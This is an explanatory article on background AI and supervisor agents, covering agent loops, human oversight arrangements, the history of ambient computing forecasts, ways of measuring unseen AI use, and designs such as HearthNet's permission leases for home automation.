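# Background AI and supervisor agents in everyday environments

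## What is background AI, and what does a supervisor agent do?

Background AI is artificial intelligence that runs without anyone asking for it each time, and without a screen or conversation that shows it at work. Examples include software that retimes traffic lights as queues build up, a controller that turns down a flat's heating when electricity gets expensive, and a program that reorders a shop's stock overnight. Most people know AI from chatbots, which answer when someone types something. With background AI, people may live with a system for years and experience only its effects, such as a green light, a cool bedroom or a full shelf.

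By the late 1990s, engineers were calling this prospect "ambient intelligence". The AI agent is newer. It is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out through software or devices, reads the results and continues. A home or a hospital ward might run a dozen of them. One proposal is to coordinate them with a supervisor agent, which divides the work among the other agents, settles conflicts between them, and approves or refuses their actions. A supervisor agent is software, so having one does not mean that a person is supervising.

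### How an agent works

An agent works in a loop. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on identifying agents that browse the web, gives the steps: the agent observes the current situation, reasons about what to do next, selects an action, executes it through a tool, and considers the result when selecting the next action. A tool is any software or equipment the model can operate, from a search engine to a thermostat.

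Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by the company that makes the Claude models, describes an employee asking Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the expense through the employer's system. That system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no figure for the cap, so it might ask the employee whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. If she agrees, it reads the policy, revises its plan and continues. The model came up with the step of fetching the policy after reading the rejection, without anyone having programmed that step in advance.

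An older engineering guide, Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, uses "agent" for systems like this one, where the model directs its own process, and "workflow" for systems that follow a path programmers have fixed in code. An engineer can work out a workflow's steps in advance by reading its code, but an agent's next step also depends on how the model interprets the results of its earlier steps. Plenty of background AI is a workflow or something simpler, and the guide advises developers to add complexity only when they need it.

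The model is also only one part of an agent. Anthropic lists three others: the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails the model runs under; the tools; and the environment, which determines which files and systems the agent can access. Two heating agents built on the same model can therefore behave quite differently if only one harness limits each temperature change to two degrees.

An ambient agent starts when an event occurs, such as a sensor reading, an incoming message or a change in the price of power, rather than when someone asks, as the employee with the receipts did. In *Introducing ambient agents*, written for LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, Chase (2025) describes his own email assistant, which drafts a reply when a message arrives. Several such agents can run at once because none of them needs a person to converse with it.

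An employee who makes a request knows what she asked for, so she can check the result against it, and she is probably at her screen when it arrives. A tenant whose radiator goes cold at six has neither advantage. Without a request, someone also has to decide when the agent should act. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey that draws on 435 works, calls the stored conditions that govern this "trigger state". If the conditions are too loose, the agent intervenes when it shouldn't, and if they are too strict, it does nothing when it could help.

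This kind of agent also relies heavily on records stored earlier. A stored preference can set the details of a new action without the user noticing, a saved credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire, and a summary written months ago can override newer evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. Agents that wait for requests can also rely on outdated records, but their users have a chance to notice the problem because they say what they want each time. Ding and colleagues found that researchers had put more work into accumulating and retrieving such records than into governing or removing them.

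Background AI can also make decisions very frequently. *S5-SHB Agent* (Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a smart home whose sensors report every 10 seconds and whose agents run every 20 seconds, whether or not anyone has asked for anything. That comes to 4,320 rounds a day. In every round, seven agents, each responsible for an area such as security or climate, each produce a decision, for a total of about 30,000 decisions a day.

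Chase wants ambient agents to involve a person at some points. His email assistant can flag a document that awaits his signature, ask whether he wants to attend a conference, or hold a draft until he has approved or edited it. Escalation is the general word for handing a decision to a person through an alert, a question or an approval request. LangChain's *UX for Agents, Part 2* describes the screen that would collect such requests as an inbox through which humans assist agents, and calls this "a bit of a chilling thought".

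A supervisor agent builds on a pattern Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, in which a central model splits up a task, assigns the parts to other models and combines their results. Each worker agent handles one area, such as heating or door locks. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a small version built for the home, with one supervisor, two worker agents, a fourth agent that only keeps records, and about ten devices. The worker agents can propose a change to a light or a speaker, but the supervisor must check it and issue a short-lived permission before it takes effect.

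### Three ways of being unseen

People call background AI "invisible", and the word covers at least three situations, each of which needs its own remedy.

Sometimes a person cannot see the device. For example, an office's lights and ventilation may respond to a motion sensor hidden behind a ceiling tile. A worker sitting below it cannot tell that anything in the room detects her. A label on the wall would fix most of this problem.

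In other cases, people can see the device but not whether it is working. A speaker on a kitchen shelf can look the same whether it is idle or processing what the family just said. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that follow human conversation, distinguishes between foreground and background activity. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots.) In the foreground, the agent makes a suggestion to the user. In the background, it suggests nothing and makes a series of tool calls only to update its own picture of the situation, for instance by retrieving logs of earlier interactions. The family would need a sign while this activity is happening, or a record they could read later. A label would not help, because they already know they own a speaker.

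The decision itself is the hardest thing to spot. In the *HearthNet* demonstration, a user had said he was working from home, and the system had set the lights to suit. When a scheduled evening routine came due, a worker agent proposed dimming the lights to 20%. The supervisor ranked the user's explicit request above the schedule and left the lights alone. As Zhan and colleagues intended, people in the project's group chat could read the reasoning, but anyone else in the room saw no change in the lights. People have nothing to notice when a decision leaves things as they are, or when a shop's software never offers them a discount. An indicator light does not help here, because the person would need to be told that the system made a decision about them, and preferably why.

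### The people around the system

Wherever background AI runs, there are three roles. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system and can change how it behaves. The account holder is the person who set up the system and controls its settings. An affected person is anyone the system acts on who does not control those settings, such as a guest, tenant, patient, worker or passer-by.

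Writing on agents mostly speaks of a "user" instead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines the user as the entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request. That suits the employee with her receipts. It suits background AI badly, because an event may have started the loop, and then no human user exists in this sense at all. Where a supervisor hands out the work, the worker agent's "user" is another piece of software. The guest asleep in the spare room, whose radiator the system has just turned down, does not appear anywhere in the scheme. (The essay also gives "operator" a different meaning, a person who drives the work and calls on the agent for help.)

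Human oversight is a person's ability to notice what a system does, understand it well enough to judge it, and stop or correct it. The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI list several approaches, including human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system run and can step in.

*SHACR* (2026), a framework for repairing home automation rules that contradict each other, keeps a human in the loop. The software scans the flat, explains the conflict and recommends a repair. Once the resident approves, it applies the repair and checks that the contradiction has gone. At the most autonomous level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the person is an "observer", who can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise change anything. An observer is only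 barely on the loop. If the heating is set wrongly in January, they can only turn it off, which leaves the home cold. Not everyone uses these terms the same way, and Chase applies "human-in-the-loop" to any contact between agent and person, including a plain notification.

One system can combine both arrangements. In the Claude apps, users can set individual actions to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so the agent can, for example, read a calendar freely but need approval before it sends an invitation. People also move from one arrangement to the other as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted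 the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring, although part of the change may come from users switching off a default that asks for approval each time.

These people started the session themselves and have a screen in front of them. Nobody in a household is in that position, and even if someone were, they couldn't approve everything at 4,320 rounds a day. For most of what background AI does in a home, the realistic choice is between a human on the loop and no human at all.

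### The tenant's flat

In this invented example, an 81-year-old woman rents a flat with four worker agents. One controls the heating, one reminds her to take her medication, one looks after the front door, and one keeps energy costs down. A supervisor agent oversees all four. Her daughter lives elsewhere and holds the account. A care worker visits every day and depends on the door agent to get in. The landlord owns the electric heating. The company that sells the service also runs it.

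The company is the operator and the daughter is the account holder. The care worker and the tenant are both affected persons, and the tenant cannot change any settings in her own home. The landlord fits none of the roles well, because the agents run his equipment day and night but he neither operates the software nor controls its settings.

On a cold evening, the price of power jumps at five o'clock. This starts the energy agent's loop, and the agent proposes lowering the heating from 21°C to 18°C while power is expensive. But the medication agent has health rules for the tenant that call for warmth. Both agents' goals involve the same radiators, so the supervisor has to choose between them or find a compromise.

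Researchers have already built most of the parts. The smart home that Rangila and colleagues designed has a health agent with a priority of 0.9, an energy agent with a priority of 0.6, and an arbitration agent that handles conflicts between them. Its devices also have simple built-in rules that work even if every AI model fails, and these take effect when the temperature drops below 16°C. In the tenant's flat, neither 21°C nor 18°C would trigger such a rule, so the agents would choose between the two temperatures.

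Nobody has set the system up to send the tenant anything. If the supervisor keeps the flat warm, she will not learn that there was a decision to make. If it lets the flat cool, she may feel the cold and blame the weather or the landlord. The daughter might get an approval request on her phone, which would put her in the loop, or she might have a live log and a button to reverse the change, which would put her on the loop for as long as she was watching. The care worker will find out how warm the room is on arriving in the morning.

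## Why do people expect most AI to work out of sight, and is it happening?

The forecast combines two claims. The first is that most AI work will happen out of sight. The second is that a supervising system will coordinate that work, so that people deal only with the supervisor or with no system at all. Either could come true without the other. For example, a city could have thousands of unseen controllers that never communicate with each other, or an office could run a supervisor agent that shows its every step on a screen.

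People who expect most AI to work out of sight do not necessarily expect a single AI to run the world. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, expects 99% of AI to work out of sight, but he also expects a great many separate AIs, with no single one in charge.

### Weiser's disappearing computers

The idea that computers should work out of sight is older than the AI it is now applied to. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, a 1991 essay in *Scientific American*, Mark Weiser of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto argued that the most profound technologies are those that disappear. He thought the idea of a "personal" computer was misplaced because the machine sat in a world of its own and demanded attention. He wanted hundreds of small computers in every room, which people would use with no more thought than they give to the wires in the walls.

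Weiser's model was the electric motor. At the turn of the twentieth century, a typical factory had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Once motors became small and cheap, each tool could have its own, and later a single machine could have many. Weiser noted that the shop manual of a typical car showed 22 motors and 25 solenoids, which start the engine, clean the windscreen and lock the doors. He thought a driver who paid close attention might be able to tell when she activated one, but he saw no point in her doing so.

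Weiser's laboratory had already built some of this. Staff wore badges, first developed at an Olivetti laboratory in Cambridge, that let receivers around the building track where each person was. Doors opened only for people wearing the right badge, and phone calls were forwarded to whichever room the recipient was in. Appointment diaries were filled in automatically, because several people spending time in one room probably meant a meeting, and the files open on that room's display were probably its subject. Weiser stressed that a computer given only its room location could adapt "without requiring even a hint of artificial intelligence".

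He also imagined a day in the life of a woman called Sal. It begins when her alarm clock senses her rolling restlessly and quietly asks whether she wants coffee, though it recognizes only "yes" and "no". The clock already resembles a simple ambient agent, because an event triggers it and it asks a person before anything happens.

Weiser used "disappear" in two senses. In the first, a person learns something so well that she stops noticing it, as when she takes in a street sign without consciously reading it. He attributed this to human psychology, and the sign remains visible to anyone who wants to look at it. In the second, the computer is hidden from view, inside a light switch or an oven. For the tenant in the invented flat, the energy agent has disappeared only in the second sense, because she never learned to use it.

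Weiser and John Seely Brown, who ran the Palo Alto centre, developed the first sense in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996). They used "periphery" to mean whatever people are attuned to without attending to it. A driver listens to the radio or her passenger and ignores the engine, but she notices an odd engine noise at once, so she must have been attuned to the engine all along. In their account, a calm technology moves easily from the periphery to the centre of attention and back. The artist Natalie Jeremijenko made an example for their building by attaching a length of string to a small motor wired to the office network. The string twitched as data went by, so people nearby could tell how busy the network was without looking at a screen.

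Much background AI isn't calm by this standard. An engine makes noise whether or not its maker wanted it to, but software that changes a price or leaves a radiator alone is silent, so someone has to deliberately add a signal like the twitching string.

### Europe's forecast for 2010

European researchers took up Weiser's idea under the name "ambient intelligence". ERCIM's *Special Theme*, in a European research consortium's magazine, described it as essentially an elaboration of his vision. In Punie's account, the technology operates in the background, but it also knows people's characteristics and preferences and takes care of needs they have not expressed as well as those they have. Weiser had done without these added abilities, which a badge and a door lock do not have.

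In 2000 ISTAG, a group that advised the European Commission on information technology, launched an exercise with 35 experts to imagine ordinary life in 2010. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) compiled the results. *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6*, a Commission news item on CORDIS, describes one scenario in which a man called Dimitrios carries a voice-activated gateway or digital version of himself in his clothes or body.

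This digital double handles his calls while he has coffee with colleagues. It also picks up a query from the double of an older man nearby, who has left home without his medicine. Dimitrios takes the same drug, so his double sends back a list of pharmacies without revealing his name. The list goes to the other man's double, to spare the man needless information. Dimitrios takes no part in the exchange. This scene already contains most of what later writers predict, including software that deals with other software because people have limited attention.

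In *Ambient Intelligence*, José, Rodrigues and Otero (2010) described a field that one vision had driven from its conception. After ten years, they would have expected enduring principles and a growing body of solved problems. Instead, they found that much of the effort still went into building systems, often from scratch, that could bring the scenarios to life. *AmI Innovation Narrative*, a history of the field, quotes this passage and concludes that the intelligence in ambient intelligence had not matured by 2010. Cheap sensors and networks could not supply the judgement Dimitrios's double needed to decide, for example, whether to reveal his name to a stranger.

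### Kelly's 99% and Chase's inbox

In 2009 Kelly wrote for Edge, a website that collects essays by scientists and writers, that the real disruption from AI would come from putting modest intelligence into vending machines, shoes, books and tax returns. People would use it like electricity, even wasting it on things that seem silly. At first they would not recognise it as intelligence. "Its very ubiquity will hide it," he wrote. The code would run in boring warehouses, people would reach it through any screen, and nobody could say where it was.

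By 2014 he was describing AI as a utility that would be supremely boring and "almost invisible except when it blinks off" (quoted on downes.ca).

Over the years he changed his mind about how many AIs there would be. The 2009 essay imagined a single planet-sized intelligence spread thinly over the web, with every connected device drawing on it and contributing to it. He thought a standalone mind would be handicapped. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, a memo he wrote in November 2024 and posted on his blog, The Technium, in August 2025, he insisted on speaking of AIs in the plural. He pointed out that nobody finances or regulates "the Machine". People manage aeroplanes, toasters and X-ray equipment in different ways, and he expected them to manage different AIs differently too.

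The 99% figure comes from a podcast recorded on 12 November 2025. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 845 transcript* (2025), which is software-generated and may contain errors, Kelly says that people will never encounter 99% of the AIs they will make, because those AIs will be dealing with other AIs. He also says that 99% of the AI "compute cycle" will be invisible. He approves, because he thinks technologies succeed by becoming invisible. The last 1% would get human-like interfaces, because people find those easy to work with.

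The first figure counts systems, while the second measures computing work. A single popular chatbot could use more computing than a million heating controllers, so the first figure might be right even if the second is badly wrong. Kelly gave neither a date nor a calculation in that answer, so the 99% is probably best read as "nearly all".

Harrison Chase of LangChain gives more detail about how the change would happen, though he has a commercial interest in his forecast. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 talk *LIVE*, he compared ambient agents with chatbots. People usually talk to one chatbot at a time, or a few, whereas thousands of ambient agents can run at once, triggered by events. A chatbot can use a tool only once or twice before it has to reply, because the person waiting soon gets bored and leaves. Nobody is waiting for an ambient agent, so it has time to plan, check its own work and use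 many tools.

In Chase's version, people stay involved, as he does with his own email assistant. He described them approving refunds, rewriting an action the agent has proposed, or going back to the tenth step of a hundred to change what happened there. One reason he gave is that agents can learn from their users' reactions. He expects most of the work to happen out of sight, but with a fair number of decisions sent to people through an inbox. They would therefore still encounter the agents, unlike in Kelly's description.

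### The case for the first claim

The main argument is that human attention is limited. Weiser hoped that computers in the background would relieve information overload, and Chase makes a similar point by comparing one chat with thousands of agents. People are awake for about sixteen hours a day, which limits how much AI output they can read or listen to. Software triggered by events has no such limit. If the total amount of AI work keeps growing, most of the growth must eventually happen where nobody is looking.

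That is almost a matter of arithmetic, but only if somebody finds the extra work worth paying for. A company can judge whether an agent that clears invoices saves it money, but a household will struggle to tell whether an agent that adjusts the radiators all night has achieved anything.

The price of running a model therefore matters more for background AI than for chatbots. The smart home that Rangila and colleagues designed involves roughly 30,000 decisions a day. If each decision required a call to a commercial model, at a hundredth of a penny per call, the bill would be about £3 a day, or £90 a month. Few households would pay that to keep their rooms comfortable. At a thousandth of a penny per call, the bill would be £9 a month, which some households might pay.

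In 2009 Kelly thought background intelligence should ideally be free. Fifteen years later he was more cautious. In a memo for The Technium, he noted that answering a question with a large language model cost far more than answering it with the older AI Google had used for years, and that AI companies were charging less than their services cost. He expected this to slow adoption.

Cheaper models also compete with software that contains no model. A rule that turns the hall light off after ten minutes costs nothing each time it runs, and its owner can predict what it will do. Weiser's badges worked on rules of about this complexity. Background computing could therefore keep spreading while background AI remained a small part of it, confined to jobs that are hard to write as rules, such as reading a message or weighing a tenant's health against her electricity bill.

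The remaining argument is that AI agents can deal with each other directly. A delivery company's scheduling agent could arrange a time with the agent on someone's front door, without waiting for a person to pick up a phone. This would multiply the exchanges that nobody reads, but it would not necessarily remove anyone from the process. If the agents exchange forty messages and the resident then gets one that says "parcel at four", she has seen the only part she cared about, but the other forty still count towards Kelly's 99%.

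### Objections

Some critics doubt that calm is worth aiming for. Yvonne Rogers, a researcher in human-computer interaction, argued in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (2006) that fifteen years of work had produced nothing much like Weiser's world, and that the field should try to engage people instead of calming them. She pointed out that people are resourceful with tools, combining and adapting them in ways no designer planned. They can only do this with tools they know they have. A tenant who could see the price of power and the temperature together might decide to heat the bedroom early and sit in the kitchen at six, but she can't make that choice if an agent silently decides for her.

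Rogers was arguing about what people should build, so her objection does not make the forecast false. A landlord or power company, which often pays for the system, may want heating control that runs unnoticed, whatever the tenant prefers. Her objection does suggest that people who choose for themselves will sometimes choose the visible version.

In *Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2007), Genevieve Bell and Paul Dourish argued that researchers kept placing ubiquitous computing in a near future that was always about to arrive. They thought it had already arrived, in a messier form than the pioneers imagined, and that researchers were overlooking it. The dates support their point about postponement. Weiser expected his kind of computing to become dominant over twenty years, or by 2011, and ISTAG's date was 2010. In the 2025 podcast, Kelly told TWiT that "we're still at day one".

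The hardware Weiser envisioned arrived more or less on time, but it has taken up more of people's attention instead of less. His laboratory built computers in three sizes: inch-scale "tabs", page-sized "pads" and wall-sized "boards". People now own phones, tablets and large screens in roughly those sizes. But Weiser meant pads to be like scrap paper, lying around for anyone to pick up, and he wrote that a pad people had to carry from place to place would be a failure. Hundreds of millions of people carry a phone all day and look at it constantly.

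Missed dates are a good reason to distrust the next forecast date, but a weaker reason to think that background AI will never arrive. The obstacle in 2010 was the systems' lack of intelligence, and language models have since supplied a good deal of it. A program can now read an ordinary email, work out what the sender wants and take several steps in response, which no technology available to the ISTAG experts could do.

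Weiser and Kelly both draw a comparison with electricity, but it fails in an important way because background AI makes decisions. Every socket in a building supplies the same voltage, whoever is using it, whereas two tenants with identical radiators may get different temperatures if AI controls the heating. Weiser saw no point in a driver noticing the motor that locks her car doors, because it only responds to her key, but she would have good reason to notice if software decided when to lock them.

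Electricity and AI also fail differently. When power "blinks off", everyone in the room knows. Kelly's phrase implies that people will also notice when AI goes wrong, but they often won't, because a model that misjudges a situation usually keeps running and its result looks like any other. If the supervisor misreads the tenant's health rules and her flat drops to 18°C, she sees no outage because the heating is still on.

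The comparison with electric motors is more accurate about the speed of adoption. To use the motors, companies had to change buildings laid out around a central engine and the way they organised work. Kelly expects AI to need similar changes. He wrote in late 2024 that even without further advances, organisations and households would take five to ten years to absorb the AI that already existed.

Weiser himself raised the most serious worry, that hundreds of computers in every room, all able to sense the people near them, could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy". He hoped that cryptography, built in from the start, would keep private data private. Encryption protects a message from eavesdroppers but not from the company that receives it, which has to read the data to provide the service. In background AI, that company is usually the operator.

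### Products people already have

Several products now do some work without being asked. In February 2025, Amazon introduced Alexa+, the version of its voice assistant built on language models, and said the assistant would sometimes speak first, for example to suggest leaving early because of heavy traffic. Google's Gemini for Home, which began rolling out that October, can condense many hours of home camera footage into a short daily summary. OpenAI's Pulse, a personal agent introduced in September 2025, does research for a user overnight and presents the results as cards in the morning.

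In all three products, a schedule or an event starts the work and a person sees the result, which fits Chase's forecast better than Kelly's. These products have to come into view at some point, because a traffic warning is useless if nobody hears it. A company that wants customers to renew a subscription also has reason to remind them that the assistant is there. Launch announcements describe what a company intends to sell, so they are poor evidence of how often the assistant in an ordinary home does anything unasked.

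Clinics have adopted AI on a larger scale, using software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in northern California, reported in 2025 that its doctors had used such software more than 2.5 million times in about a year. The industry calls these products "ambient scribes", but "ambient" here refers to the microphone. The scribe stays out of the way during the conversation, as Weiser wanted, but the doctor still switches it on for each consultation and reads the draft before signing it. The patient, who is an affected person, knows that the software is listening only if somebody tells her.

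Visible use has meanwhile become enormous. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. That is evidence against Kelly's 2014 line if he meant that AI would be a dull utility few people thought about. It is much weaker evidence against his 99% figure, because it counts people, whereas Kelly was counting AIs and computing. If visible use doubled over the next few years while background use grew tenfold, the visible share, already small, would still fall by about four-fifths.

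### What to count

Whether the first claim has come true depends heavily on the unit. Take a home with the Rangila system's 30,240 decisions a day, and suppose that each decision is one call to a model. Suppose also that the family asks a chatbot for something 30 times a day, again at one call each. The share of calls that no person started is then

30,240 ÷ (30,240 + 30) = 99.9%.

By this measure, Kelly's forecast has already come true in that home, even though the family spends its evenings talking to a chatbot and has never thought about the heating.

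Background AI makes up a smaller share of the same home's AI use when measured by computing instead of by number of decisions. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and the number of tokens is a rough guide to the computing used. If each heating or lighting decision takes 200 tokens and each of the family's requests takes 50,000, because the chatbot searches the web and writes long answers, the background share is about 80%. If the requests are bigger jobs of 500,000 tokens each, such as writing a program, it falls to 29%. These token counts are invented, but differences of that size between a small control decision and a long research task are quite plausible. Background systems probably make far more decisions than people make requests, but they could use less computing for as long as people keep giving AI large tasks.

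How much AI work counts as background also depends on what it means for a person to start it. The employee who asked Claude to submit her receipts typed one message, but the agent may have called the model dozens of times to carry out her request. Counting only typed messages would treat nearly all of those calls as background. It is better to trace each call back to its origin and count them all as started by her, because she knew the work was going on and could judge the result.

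Some model calls are also hard to trace to a human request. Suppose the daughter sets a rule in March that the flat should save energy when prices are high, and the rule starts the energy agent in November. In a sense she started it, but eight months earlier and from another house. It would be reasonable to record such calls separately as standing instructions, with the date and the person who gave them, and to have other categories for calls set off by a sensor, a message or another agent. The share of model calls with no recent human request would then be a fair measure of the first claim, as long as whoever published it also gave the share of computing.

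The companies that run models hold part of the data. They can tell whether a call came from their own chat app or from another company's software. But either a person or a motion sensor might have triggered a call from another company's software, and the two can look identical to the company running the model. The agent's developer would have to label the calls to distinguish them. Models that run on a device in the home may never appear in those companies' records.

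### Who would do the coordinating

None of these counts is evidence for or against the second claim. A home could make 30,000 unseen decisions a day with seven agents that worked independently, or with a set of fixed priorities. The motors in Weiser's car had nothing like a supervisor agent over them, and the two digital doubles in the ISTAG scenario settled the question of the medicine directly with each other. Kelly's description of AIs dealing with other AIs could equally mean peers exchanging messages or a supervisor giving orders.

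His insistence on many separate AIs is in some tension with the idea of a supervisor but doesn't rule one out. He denies that a single AI runs the world, but a supervisor for one flat is much smaller. His view also fits well with coordination within a product. In the same memo he writes that people invented agents to oversee the different kinds of action and intelligence that a task requires, and he expects commercial AIs to combine dozens of types inside one product.

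Coordination is harder when the products come from different companies. Kelly told the podcast that AIs, like machines in general, would differ in their business models and in the rules that govern them. In the tenant's flat, one company sells the whole service, so a supervisor is easy to imagine. If the landlord had bought the heating agent from one firm and the care agency had brought a door agent from another, each firm would have to let someone else's software block its agent's actions. A manufacturer that is liable for a boiler has good reason not to allow that.

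The second claim therefore needs a separate test. One could count the homes, shops and hospital wards where several agents from different makers run together, and then count how many of those have a single piece of software that can refuse what the others propose. *HearthNet* shows that researchers can build such a system when they control every part of it.

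## How does a supervisor agent coordinate the others?

Researchers designed supervisor agents for homes nearly twenty years before they used language models to control household devices. The early designs had much of the same structure as the newer ones, but no good way to handle unanticipated requests.

### Supervisors before language models

*Agent-Based Home Simulation and Control* (De Carolis, Cozzolongo and colleagues, 2005) describes C@sa, a house run by a hierarchy of agents. At the bottom, each "operator" agent reads a sensor or controls a device such as an air conditioner. Above them, a supervisor agent decides what the devices should do together. Interactor agents communicate with residents by voice, by touch screen or through a virtual butler.

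The supervisor acts on what De Carolis and colleagues call the user's "presumed preferences", so it works with probabilities. Suppose the room is hot and humid, and the comfort supervisor estimates from the temperature, the humidity and the resident's heart rate that there is an 80% chance she is uncomfortable. Opening the window is worth 10 points if she is and costs 5 points if she isn't. The expected value of opening it is

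0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7,

so the supervisor opens it. If the chance were only 30%, the value would be −0.5 and the window would stay shut. The numbers are invented, but C@sa weighs actions in this way. The supervisor then sends a request to each device agent. In one example it asks for light blue lighting, dry air at 24°C and the smell of a sea breeze.

C@sa has a separate supervisor for each service, such as comfort, security or entertainment, and its designers describe no agent above them. On a hot night, the comfort supervisor might try to open the window while the security supervisor tries to keep it shut, and no agent is responsible for resolving the conflict. The group tried the system only in a 3D simulation meant for architects. Ten years later, *An Agent Architecture for Adaptive Supervision and Control of Smart Environments* (Ferilli, De Carolis and colleagues, 2015) put a single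 "butler" agent in charge of the whole house.

At IBM, Kephart and Chess (2003) argued in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* that large computer systems were becoming too complicated for people to configure and should manage themselves according to goals from their administrators. Each part of the system would have an "autonomic manager" that monitors its equipment, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it in a continuous loop, using the same store of knowledge at every step. On a web server, the manager might detect that pages are loading slowly, trace the delay to a shortage of memory, plan to add more, and then add it. A manager can get its goals from its designer, another manager with authority over it, or an agreement with an equal, so a supervisor and its workers can run the same loop.

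Under this arrangement, people set goals and leave the actions to the software. Kephart and Chess expected this to reduce human errors, but they warned that any mistake in the goals would have much larger consequences and be very hard to trace. If the tenant's daughter types 17°C instead of 21°C as the flat's target, the agents will hold it at 17°C all winter, and no part of the system will detect a fault.

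### What language models added

Smart speakers could turn on a kitchen light when asked, but they couldn't act on "make it cozy in here" unless someone had already written a routine for that phrase. In *Sasha*, King, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave such requests to a language model, along with a list of the home's rooms, devices and settings. They told the model to choose new settings, or to refuse if the devices couldn't do the job. For a lasting goal, such as using natural light when the sun is out, the model wrote a routine triggered by a sensor.

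The model relies largely on device names. If the list contains a "lamp", the model can use what it learned about lamps from its training text, including that people use them for reading and for atmosphere. The same lamp labelled "device 7" would give it much less information. King and colleagues asked 20 people to judge the model's plans and found seven common kinds of failure. They then split the task into several reasoning steps, and after that the model picked fewer unrelated devices.

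A supervisor built on a language model can divide a vague request among worker agents even if no one has written a rule for that request, but the vaguer the request, the more the model determines the result.

### HearthNet step by step

HearthNet, the small home system with one supervisor and two worker agents, runs on real devices. The supervisor, which Zhan and colleagues call the root agent, runs on a Mac mini and takes commands through the messaging app Telegram. One of the worker agents, which they call managers, runs on a small PC and controls lights, speakers and heating or cooling through Home Assistant, a home automation program. The other runs on an Android phone and taps the screen as a person would, to operate the apps of devices that can't be controlled any other way.

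The fourth agent, the librarian, copies the agents' messages into Git, the software that programmers use to track changes to code. Git gives every entry, or commit, its own identifier, so any agent can check whether it is working from the latest one. The librarian holds no passwords for the devices and cannot issue commands.

Every request goes through four stages. In the first, called "ground", the agent that receives a message loads the policy and the latest record of the devices. The policy is a file that sets out which devices each worker agent may use and within what limits. Each message starts a fresh call to a language model, and the agents don't rely on memories of their own, so an agent that has just restarted should behave like one that has been running all week.

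In "propose", the supervisor splits the request into tasks and the worker agents turn them into exact commands. In the demonstration, a user wrote that he was working from home. Before anything in the room changed, one worker agent proposed setting the lights below 60% brightness and the speaker below 30% volume, and the phone agent proposed turning off the television through its app.

In "verify and grant", the supervisor checks that each proposal is based on the latest record, fits the user's current intent and complies with the policy. If so, it issues a short-lived permission called an actuation lease. In "execute and record", the worker agent sends the command and the lease to an adapter, a simple program that passes commands to the device. The librarian records the proposal, the decision and the result.

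IBM's loop has no equivalent of "verify and grant", because the manager that plans a change also carries it out. HearthNet's worker agents need fresh permission before each change, which gives the supervisor control over everything they do but makes it indispensable. Zhan and colleagues explain how the supervisor reassigns or retries tasks when a worker agent crashes, but they describe no substitute for the supervisor. If the Mac mini fails, no agent can change anything until it is running again. The models run in outside companies' data centres, so losing the internet connection would have much the same effect.

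### What a lease contains

Each lease states:

- which worker agent may use it
- the device, or type of device, it covers
- the permitted operation and the range of values
- the commit that was current when the supervisor approved the action
- the version of the policy the supervisor applied
- when the lease expires
- the reason for the decision, in words a person can read.

The current commit is needed because a properly authorised command can be wrong by the time it arrives. Suppose the supervisor lets a worker agent turn on a fan heater while the family is in the living room. The agent crashes before sending the command, the family goes out, and the agent restarts and sends it. The lease is genuine and may not have expired, so only a comparison with the latest record shows that the situation has changed.

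Zhan and colleagues tested a version of this by restarting a worker agent and having it repeat an old command with its old lease. The system rejected the command, and the agent had to load the current record and request a new lease.

Not every new commit should cancel a lease. The librarian adds a commit for every event, so turning on a kitchen speaker would otherwise invalidate permission to warm the bedroom. In the demonstration, the supervisor refused because the *relevant* state had changed. Somebody has to define what is relevant, which is harder than it sounds because the state of one device can matter to another, as a bedroom window does to the bedroom radiator.

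The accounts of the project also differ on which part of the system refuses stale commands. In the paper's design, the adapters refuse a stale lease, but in its demonstration the supervisor does. According to the HearthNet website, the librarian validates leases, and in HearthNet's *Multi-Agent Orchestration for Smart Homes*, a summary of the demonstration, the librarian blocks the old command. Using the adapters is the strongest arrangement. They are simple programs that compare identifiers and times, so they could refuse a stale command even if the supervisor's language model had misjudged it.

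### Results from one testbed

Zhan and colleagues ran the working-from-home request five times, and four runs completed. The other failed because the phone agent mistook one app icon for another. The median delay from message to result was 8 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for language models. Most people wouldn't notice that delay when a system adjusts the heating, but they would when waiting for a hallway light to turn on.

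The system also resolved 5 of 5 conflicts, rejected 5 of 5 stale commands and 5 of 5 expired or invalid leases, and refused nothing it should have allowed. Five trials of each are too few to show much about reliability. A system that handled only 55% of conflicts correctly would still resolve five in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The stale command result is more convincing than the conflict result if the check just compares identifiers, because such code gives the same answer each time. Resolving a conflict depends on a language model's judgement, which may fail when the wording or the situation changes.

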